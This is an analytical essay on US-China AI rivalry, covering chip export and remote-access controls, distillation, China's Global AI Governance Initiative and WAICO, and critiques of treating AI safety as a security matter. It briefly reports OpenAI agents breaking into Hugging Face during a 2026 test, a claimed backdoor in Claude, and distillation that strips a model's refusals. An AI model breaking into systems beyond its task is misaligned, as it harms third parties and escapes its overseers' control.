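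According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), a House committee found that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May 2026. Sellers had requested approval for more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The approvals did not necessarily lead to sales, however, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

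The approvals expose a disagreement among people who all want America to lead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". He would give American buyers the best chips first and in the largest numbers, and he has long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Nvidia would profit from that policy, but the reasoning is the same as Rubio's: the United States can set conditions on a country that runs on American chips. Supporters of strict denial answer that a rival can train its models on a chip no matter who made it. The goal of keeping the lead can justify either selling or refusing to sell, so it does not settle how tight the controls should be.

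### The rule on remote access

Companies based in China that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers over the internet. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

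The US Commerce Department addressed remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, in a rule that took effect three days later. Sellers now need a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 H200s, at roughly 16,000 TPP each. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings.

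Under the rule, an operator that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, but American companies there can avoid this requirement by filing monthly reports.

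A threshold of 750 chips looks odd beside approvals for nearly 880,000. Part of the explanation is that a rented data centre can contain chips that are newer than the H200 and that China is not allowed to buy at all. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips for their latest models. If he is right, the limit on sales had not stopped these companies from using the chips that mattered most.

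Smuggling also gets chips past the export controls. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of it, but at the December hearing he conceded that "computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Commerce had by then blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had not believed it was doing this. Bessent declared on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", but this was premature. The rule was one day old, gave existing data centres three months to comply, and relies on their operators to find out who owns their customers.

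### Copying models and limiting access to them

A country that controls every chip can still lose some of its lead if a rival learns from its finished models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the expense. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The United States accuses Chinese developers of doing it to American models without permission, which would mean that each American advance also helps the followers.

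Such copying is hard to prove from outside. Requests made for distillation can look like ordinary use, and two models may resemble each other because both learned from the same public text. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that efforts to limit distillation and tighter chip controls could widen the gap between the leading American and Chinese models through 2027. That forecast implies that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, but it does not show which of them copied or how much they gained. If DePue's claim about Blackwell chips is true, distillation would explain less of their progress.

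Distillation can also make AI less safe. A developer that trains a new model on another model's answers about chemistry or programming can leave out its refusals, so the new model may have the abilities without the safeguards. Chinese and American officials both have reason to worry about this, whichever country is ahead.

Limits on foreign access to models can keep a rival from using a model in an attack or training a copy on its answers. The June 2026 suspension affecting Anthropic's models was a limit of this kind. Such limits can also keep a hospital or bank abroad from using the same model to find weaknesses in its own computers, and they do not affect models that anyone can already download.

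Biden's Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but Commerce has meanwhile removed that requirement in the November rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) presents the change as part of a move from worldwide licensing to more targeted controls. Removing the requirement is hard to defend on a strict version of the argument for keeping ahead, because someone who steals or buys the weights needs neither distillation nor the chips that trained the model.

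### Talking from a position of strength

People whose priority is keeping the American lead can still accept some agreements with China. Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that the understanding does not slow American laboratories or help Chinese ones. By the same test, he can accept exchanges on testing and warnings about incidents, but not McGuire's proposed bargain, because it would modestly constrain American capabilities.

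The test is less clear on a battlefield. Armed forces want AI partly because machines react faster than people. A government that waits for human approval therefore gives up some speed, and a rival that secretly did not wait could gain an advantage. Bessent's account is also unclear about what the promise covers. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions".

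Critics object that denying technology to China undermines safety talks. Chinese officials who believe that Washington wants to hold their country back may suspect that safety proposals have the same aim. They also have a practical reason to stay silent, because an engineer who explains how a Chinese company tests its models may reveal the models' capabilities and the chips they run on, which American investigators would like to know.

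The events of November give this objection limited support. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the day after Commerce announced the new rule. Two days later, the Chinese account of the summit called for more coordination on AI safety risks and did not mention the chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The curbs did not stop the leaders from talking, but they may have made officials less willing to share anything useful, which would not show in a summit statement.

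Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If so, the wish for good relations weakened the controls, as those who want to preserve the American lead fear diplomacy will do.

Defenders of keeping ahead reply to critics that talks work only from strength, because a government that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept limits. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with China. Those meetings went ahead. But to show that the pressure worked, its defenders would need to identify a concession that China made because of it. The understanding on human control is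 a poor example, since Xi had said that summer that AI should be "always under human control".

Withholding chips also gives the United States leverage only while China needs them. Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200 as China tried to build its own supply, though he thought the country was probably many years behind. The Chinese analysts in Tao's article expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing power, and think demand for cheap AI services could speed the move to domestic chips. If both assessments are right, the controls could hold China back for some years, but American negotiators would then have less to withhold.

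## The Chinese government's case for common security

Chinese officials dispute that their country and the United States are competing over AI, a description accepted both by Americans who want to talk to China and by those who mainly want to stay ahead of it. The officials present the dangers of AI as common to all countries and blame much of the tension on American pressure. In their view, a government cannot keep itself safe for long by holding another back.

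### How the argument runs

President Xi Jinping announced the founding statement of this position on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

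The Initiative calls on countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". The reasoning is that a country without AI is also vulnerable, because it may lack the engineers to defend its networks and depends on foreign companies that can cut it off. A rule that prevents accidents but keeps poorer countries from using the technology would therefore fail by Beijing's standard.

The Initiative also calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". China applies the same idea to all of its foreign policy in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*. It holds that security is indivisible, so no state should strengthen its own at the expense of another's. European governments had described security as indivisible in the 1970s, and Russia later invoked the principle against NATO enlargement. This reasoning resembles the security dilemma described by scholars.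 If the United States makes itself safer by denying China chips, China feels threatened and responds, perhaps by building its own chips or restricting the minerals that American factories need. The United States then has new reasons to feel unsafe.

This is a serious argument, and the events of 2025 and 2026 give it some support. Its weakness is that any state can claim to be insecure, and the principle does not help decide which claims are justified. Beijing can call American export controls a threat, and China's neighbours can say the same of Chinese military AI. The principle would limit both China and the United States if applied evenly, but Chinese officials apply it mostly to the United States.

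China also demands that AI stay under human control, a demand Xi repeated in July 2026, and that the United Nations lead in making the rules. It prefers the UN on principle because every country is represented there. It also has a practical reason, since developing countries are a majority in the General Assembly and many of them share China's dislike of American technology restrictions.

### What Beijing asked for between 2023 and 2025

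Much of the Initiative would be familiar to an American safety engineer. The Chinese government wants developers to test AI systems according to their level of risk and make them easier to explain and predict. It also wants "trustworthy" technologies that people can review, monitor and trace, and it wants governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups.

Other clauses are aimed at the United States without naming it. China opposes efforts to keep other countries from developing AI by "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups", and to disrupt the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It also says that foreign suppliers of AI must strictly obey the laws of the countries where they sell it, and that no one should use AI to interfere in another country's "social systems", a term that would cover the Communist Party's rule.

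The Initiative calls for AI to be available to the public under open-source terms, and also for it to remain under human control, open to monitoring and tracing. Open models make the second aim hard to achieve, and the Initiative does not address this tension.

At the United Nations, China followed the Initiative with a resolution on "capacity-building", which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, computers and data that AI requires. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, with American support, a little over three months after adopting the American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy systems. The Chinese resolution also leaves out military uses and is not binding. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a commentary published that summer, highlights the resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory" environment. To poor countries,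 the word means fair access, and to Chinese diplomats it also means no export controls aimed at China. Washington could support the text because it did not require anyone to lift such controls.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI Action Plan. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points concern development, including computing infrastructure, data, energy use, industrial applications and training for poorer countries. Beijing also proposed shared methods for testing AI risks, exchanges of information about threats, and emergency responses, and it backed a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI at the United Nations. Neither plan limits how powerful a model may become. The plans differ mainly in their declared purpose, which was dominance for the White House and wide access under common rules for Beijing.

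### What the safety framework covers

China's most detailed account of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, nonbinding guidance that a national committee on cybersecurity standards published in September 2024. Its Chinese title uses *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and its risk categories cover both.

| Risk in the 2024 framework | Examples | Nearest English term |
|---|---|---|
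| Models and algorithms | Unexplained decisions, bias, false outputs | Safety |
| Models and algorithms | Theft, tampering, inputs designed to mislead a model | Security, narrow sense |
| Data | Poisoned training data, leaks | Security, narrow sense |
| Systems and supply chains | Backdoors, attacks on computing centres, loss of access to chips | Security, narrow and wide |
| Use online and in the physical world | Cyberattacks, crime, help with weapons | Misuse, which English speakers put under either |
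| Use online | Harmful or false content | Safety, or political control of speech |
| Effects on thinking | "Information cocoons", propaganda campaigns by hostile states | Wide security, and partly neither |
| Ethics | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, AI escaping human control | Safety, and partly neither |

The row on supply chains matters most for relations with Washington. In the framework, the committee complains of countries that use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the global supply of chips, software and tools. American chip controls therefore count as an *anquan* risk in a Chinese safety document. Americans may think a Chinese delegate who raises them in a meeting about "AI safety" is changing the subject, but they fall under one of the main items on his government's list.

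The table also shows why a common list of risks would be hard to write. Loss of human control over a powerful AI system, which many Western researchers fear most, is under the same heading as threats to the traditional social order. An official could report progress in that category by working on either one.

A second version came out in September 2025. It adds a group of "derivative" risks that arise as AI spreads through society, such as lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots, and gives more attention to models that anyone can download. It also introduces a principle of trustworthy use and prevention of loss of control. The new version is closer to the concerns of Western safety researchers but keeps the political categories, so Beijing could reach agreement on the technical part without giving up anything in the rest.

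### The new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the day of the Action Plan. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that he warned delegates, many from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly". A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the organisation's treaty in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more countries that signed at the end of the month, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania.

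By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, ratified the treaty on 6 November 2026. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so and was still working to turn WAICO into a functioning body, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the treaty takes effect on 26 November. It gives the same date for the Russian government's decree accepting the treaty, so the date may apply only to Russia.

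WAICO has apparently held its first meeting. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "summit" in Beijing at which Iran asked for a department on ethics and an Iranian diplomat condemned technology restrictions and American and Israeli military use of AI. If that account is right, some members already see WAICO partly as a place to complain about Washington.

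Chinese officials justify WAICO by pointing to gaps in existing bodies. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued in November that AI governance lags behind the technology and is badly fragmented, with developing countries seriously under-represented. The remedy so far is mostly practical help. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, mentions 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning commission, also promised to coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards with other countries, according to the business news service Yicai. American officials want to set standards too, so even this cooperative project is part of a contest over whose technology others will use.

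WAICO is hard to reconcile with Beijing's demand that the United Nations lead. In 2023 Beijing supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on creating an international institution. The institution it created has its headquarters in China and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Chinese officials answer that WAICO's treaty follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports. His approval helps Beijing politically but gives the United Nations no authority over WAICO.

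The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country has joined Waico. Beijing invited the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, though the EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of AI technology. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, invited the United States just before the November summit. For now, Waico gives many developing countries a voice but does not include the United States, whose companies, along with China's, build the most powerful models.

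### Competition and "strategic stability"

Beijing objects to the word "competition" in the American formula of "responsibly managing competition." If the relationship is a competition, Chinese progress in AI is an American loss, and holding China back is good strategy. Chinese experts made this complaint after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, saying in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) that treating AI as a field of strategic competition harms cooperation between the two countries and AI development elsewhere.

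They do not deny that Chinese and American companies compete. In his November article, Xie wrote that the two countries can compete while cooperating, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. His wording is close to Sullivan's. The dispute is over whether competition describes the whole relationship or only some of what the countries do.

The Chinese government uses the phrase "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first or race to build more weapons. Chinese officials apply it to the entire relationship, and "constructive" means that the two countries should cooperate as well as avoid war.

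Managed competition and strategic stability both imply communication and the avoidance of war. Under managed competition, the United States can tighten chip controls one week and hold talks the next. Under strategic stability, as Beijing uses the phrase, each side should also avoid steps that threaten the other's basic position, such as chip controls. Washington would therefore have to concede more under strategic stability than under managed competition. Strategic stability also suits China, which is behind in AI but catching up, because a stable relationship would give it time.

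The nuclear comparison does not fully support China's case. The United States and the Soviet Union built their stability partly on inspections and agreed limits on weapons. China has declined to join negotiations on limiting its nuclear arsenal, which it says is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. In July 2024 it also suspended arms control consultations with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A government that takes stability seriously might be expected to keep such talks separate from other disputes, but Beijing says this dispute was itself a cause of instability.

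### Security at home

At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times interpreted as a clear rebuke of American policy. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studies how Chinese officials talk about AI and argues that China's central government does something similar, presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public.

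The audience is thus mostly domestic. A provincial leader or an investor may be slow to act on an ordinary economic plan, but finds it harder to ignore a matter of national survival. Zeng thinks such language persuades Chinese audiences because the country has long been anxious about its technology and the Party worries about its own security, and great-power rivalry adds to both concerns. He also thinks the policy could backfire, because the talk of threats that helps rally people at home can also push China towards an inward-looking nationalism that damages its AI industry and its hopes of leading abroad.

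Five years later, the evidence on that warning is mixed. Chinese developers have done well, and in 2026 the strength of a Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, alarmed people in Silicon Valley. Any damage securitisation has done to the industry is hard to see and hard to separate from the effects of American chip controls. The absence of rich democracies from WAICO fits Zeng's concern about leadership better, although many would probably have stayed out anyway because of their ties to Washington.

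*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes a shift from "fragmented authoritarianism" to securitisation. Scholars of China use the first term for a system in which ministries and provinces bargain over central orders and often bend them to their own interests. Treating AI as a security matter could have an advantage that Zeng's warning leaves out, because a threat gives officials who normally have competing interests a reason to follow one plan. Beijing might direct money and engineers more effectively but also make foreigners more suspicious of what those engineers build.

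### Foreign objections and Chinese replies

Critics abroad ask whose security China has in mind. In October 2019 the US government blacklisted several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, over surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Beijing denied abuses and accused Washington of interfering in its internal affairs. The 2023 Initiative opposes discrimination on grounds of ethnicity or belief and calls for privacy, but its sharpest language is against the "illegal" collection of personal information, which a state that writes its own surveillance laws can avoid while still watching its citizens closely.

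A related complaint is that China counts censorship as security. According to Project Syndicate, the binding national rules on AI that China had issued by mid-2024 dealt more with content than with specific dangers, and they required chatbots to follow "socialist values" and Party positions on sensitive subjects. Chinese officials reply that each country may govern AI according to its own conditions. This fits the Initiative's respect for policy differences and would let both sides set the matter aside. But the problem would remain in joint testing, because a Chinese laboratory may record a politically unwelcome answer as a safety failure.

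Before the Geneva meeting, an American official complained that China was rapidly deploying AI in its armed forces in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The Initiative does little to address that complaint. Its promise that AI will always remain under human control appears in a paragraph on research and development, and on military uses it calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, said in Global Times that it was the United States that tended to "weaponize AI" to keep its advantage. Both accusations may be true. Beijing has since gone further than its 2023 text, first in the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons and then, by Bessent's account, in the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

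China is reluctant to accept limits for reasons similar to America's. Many Chinese specialists see American safety proposals as insincere, or as a gambit to "lock China into second place", in Project Syndicate's summary. They regard the risks that Americans describe as distant, while export controls harm Chinese companies now. Their suspicion has some basis, since McGuire, the former American official, openly hopes for an agreement that would constrain China more than the United States. But Beijing can also use this suspicion to justify refusing any limit until Washington lifts its export controls, which no American government is likely to do. Project Syndicate argues that tying AI to the wider relationship in this way shows that in Beijing "politics comes first", though Beijing would say that Washington tied them together first.

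Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, gives one of the more candid Chinese assessments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes "growing policy contradictions on both sides". Washington says it wants to discuss common dangers while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and adding sanctions. Beijing has long called for substantive technical talks and complained of politicised ones, but when she wrote in early September it had not published a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, so the United States was shaping much of the discussion.

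Xiao criticizes Washington for its actions. Her criticism of Beijing is milder and mainly concerns what it left unsaid. But she also lists a Chinese action similar to the American ones. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Americans had meanwhile been restricting Chinese robots and power equipment on cybersecurity grounds. Xiao describes a cycle of escalation in which each government's precaution looks like an attack to the other. Beijing's theory of common security predicts this danger, but in Xiao's account China contributes to it.

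She also gives the theory's best practical example. During a test in July 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had not intended the harm. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. One case cannot show that open models improve safety on balance, since attackers can download them too, but in this case China's progress benefited Americans.

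## The case against treating AI safety as a security matter

American officials who want to talk to China and those who mainly want to stay ahead of it both treat dangerous AI as a security matter, as do Chinese officials who speak of common security. Some scholars and researchers outside government think that presenting AI safety this way is itself harmful. They make three criticisms, which are easy to confuse.

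Critics argue that a security framing narrows what counts as harm. Officials look for dangers that an enemy could exploit, so a hospital model that recommends wrong doses for children gets little attention. Critics also say the framing makes regulation look like weakness, because any rule that slows American companies seems to help China. Finally, they object that an AI system that escaped human control would threaten people everywhere, but governments that think in terms of national security tend to ask which country will gain an advantage.

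A person can accept one of these criticisms and reject the others. For instance, a government could strictly regulate its companies for national security and still ignore every harm unrelated to foreign enemies.

### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how Americans present AI as a security matter. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They then marked passages with 30 codes, or labels for the ideas a passage contains. They took the first codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first reading.

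Of the nine codes with reported totals, "security" was the most frequent, with 1,367 passages, followed by "risk" (1,135), "control" (659), "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "protection" (388), "threat" (383), "impact" (293) and "adversary" (255).

To interpret these passages, they adapted a scheme from research on climate policy that distinguishes three ways of talking about a danger.

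| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake, often from a named adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm, often without a clear enemy | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What the speaker proposes | Defence against the threat | Better management and more resilience | A balance with other public goods |
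| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

The overlaps between codes fit this scheme. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with threat only 7 times. Risk was about three times as common as threat overall, which explains only part of this nine-to-one difference. Adversary appeared with militarization 18 times and with regulation once.

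Government bodies discussed AI in terms of risk and regulation as well as militarization. In Biden's executive order of October 2023, risk accounted for 42.24% of the codes, regulation for 20.32%, and militarization for only 1.60%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67% and regulation for 3.34%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. Militarization accounted for 43.7% in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security.

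Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to each institution's job. That is plausible, but it makes the result less surprising, since a commission on national security would naturally write about armed forces and adversaries. They also suggest that threat language was more common under Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden's, but they call the evidence inconclusive. A 2020 order by Trump on the use of trustworthy AI in government was written in fairly calm language.

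Technical bodies mostly described a threat to humanity, while government bodies described a threat to the nation. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice that refer to "humanity" and to states in the plural, and often call the risk "catastrophic". In a one-sentence statement in 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. There were exceptions, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm and who wrote a long essay in 2024 about defending the "free world" against rivals such as China.

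The study shows that American institutions described the same technology in different ways, but not that the words changed any policy, because counting codes does not reveal what officials would have done if they had spoken differently. Long reports also add far more passages to the totals than one-sentence statements do. The texts the researchers discuss date from 2019 to 2024, before Trump returned to office and published his AI Action Plan.

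American policy since then has mixed the language of threats with the language of risk management. Trump's June 2026 memorandum uses threat language about competitors and companies, while his executive order of the same week is closer to risk management, with a voluntary framework for assessing models.

Threat language can keep a country in a permanent state of crisis and justify more surveillance. Risk language has drawbacks too, because constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to police themselves. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore want governments to move from threats to risks and eventually to ordinary politics. They point out that regulators already require drug companies and aircraft makers to report test results without having to declare an emergency.

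### What happens to safety engineering

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, make a more technical criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Their main concern is military use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. They argue that talk of an arms race has led developers and officials to lower the standards that safety engineers normally apply, and they think this harms national security as well as civilians.

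The argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr helped create modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will bear, from the risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should measure such risks, but in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

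No such process has produced thresholds for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and organisations devoted to AI safety have made these decisions themselves. They justify fast adoption by the need to beat China, and they discuss safety largely in terms of what a model might be able to do or whether it has the right goals. Safety engineers focus more narrowly on how a particular system could hurt people where it will be used.

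The two researchers call the change in vocabulary "safety revisionism". One of their examples is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. The engineer must know the acceptable level of risk before starting. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, developers instead set a target for a model's robustness "based on a safety case", so the argument that should show whether a system meets the target also helps to set it. Another example is red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term for trying to provoke harmful answers from a model.

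AI developers often rely on general benchmarks, which reveal little about how well a model will select targets in fog or under enemy jamming. An armed force that relies on these benchmarks can end up approving a system that nobody has tested for its actual job. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular design against particular requirements. Traditional standards can also be much more exact. At the highest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

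Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that Israeli forces used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, and that the results helped identify targets. Such models have performed poorly in Arabic. They also describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A government that sees AI danger mainly as a foreign threat may give too little attention to such faults in its own weapons.

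The same neglect can help an enemy. When armed forces use commercial models, an attacker may be able to poison the training data or find weaknesses in the civilian version that also exist in the military one. Personal information in training data could also help a foreign army find and track people. Ordinary safety work would catch some of these security problems.

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance made a claim that was easy for the researchers to criticize. He said the AI future would be won by building, not "by hand-wringing about safety", and he mentioned reliable power plants. Engineers make power plants reliable largely through safety engineering, so his goal depends on the kind of work he was dismissing.

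Under the proposed remedy, legislatures, courts and civil society would together decide how much risk, including how many deaths, is acceptable for each use. Armed forces would meanwhile keep their established testing methods. The researchers admit that setting such limits can take years or decades.

The Cold War example weakens the broader case against security framing. If the United States developed strict safety limits during a nuclear arms race, rivalry does not have to destroy safety standards. But the example may overstate how careful the United States was. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Harvard report which found that the leaders of the American nuclear programme tested weapons without properly understanding the risks of fallout. The civilian reactor programme, which was less exposed to military pressure, is the better model.

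The two researchers also dismiss too much when they call the dangers of powerful AI "speculative". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had intended it. A test for one specific use might not reveal that an agent could attack someone else's computers. Limits like Starr's also rely on estimates of how often something fails, and nobody has a good estimate for events that have rarely or never happened.

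### Rivalry as an argument against regulation

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose an AI arms race to China. That month Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. The ban did not become law, but Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sees it as the high point of a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Those who hold it think that moving faster does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk, so a government should win the race first and write the rules afterwards.

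AI companies have made similar arguments. OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that state rules could hurt American competitiveness and undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on security grounds. These companies would save money and trouble if they faced fewer rules, so there is reason to treat their warnings with caution, though the warnings may still be right. Lawmakers do not always act on them, as the failure of the ban shows.

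Abiri writes that this way of thinking has dominated since 2022, but talk of rivalry is older. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI. Competition was the most common, ahead of killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the Cold War comparison largely to the securitisation of AI. It also reports critics' complaints that the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves commercial interests.

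Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if three claims are true, and he disputes all of them. The claims are that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the country that gets ahead gains more security than it loses by releasing poorly controlled systems.

Abiri's evidence on whether a lead can last comes mostly from Stanford University's *AI Index*. On a website where users compare chatbots, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, even though private investment in AI that year was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. He says the gap narrowed because computing became cheaper, developers published many models, and researchers moved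 between companies and countries. If he is right, complaints that the Cold War comparison exaggerates China's abilities were out of date by 2025. But his figures stop in February 2025, so they don't show how large the gap is in late 2026.

Abiri uses examples from other industries to address the burden of regulation. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in 2012–2022. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

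This evidence is weaker than he suggests. The drug reform gave the regulator money and deadlines, so it shows that review can become faster, not that it takes no time. The British firms may have attracted investors because the regulator had accepted promising ones. Abiri also gives a counterexample, the American banking reforms after the financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His more modest conclusion, that the cost of regulation depends heavily on its design, is convincing.

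He tests the claim about security over three periods. In the near term, he fears cyberattacks and fake images or recordings. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved stock markets. The usual remedies are labels recording a picture's origin, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show, and legal liability, all of which depend on regulation. In the following years, AI could help more people make biological weapons, and governments would need rules for testing models and screening DNA orders. In the longer term, companies racing each other might release a system that nobody can control or recall.

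A democracy that skipped security and safety work to build the most powerful AI first might soon lose its model to thieves, who could remove the safeguards. Its rival would then have a dangerous system sooner than it otherwise would. This is an objection to the claim that democracies must be first so that the most powerful AI reflects their values.

But if AI spreads as quickly as Abiri says, domestic regulation also becomes less effective. American rules cannot stop a criminal from downloading an unregulated model from abroad. Abiri therefore wants international coordination too, but he also explains why governments in a race avoid binding limits. His argument works best against the extreme belief that speed is worth any risk. Someone who wants the United States to lead can support some safety rules and still object to one that would delay a model by a year.

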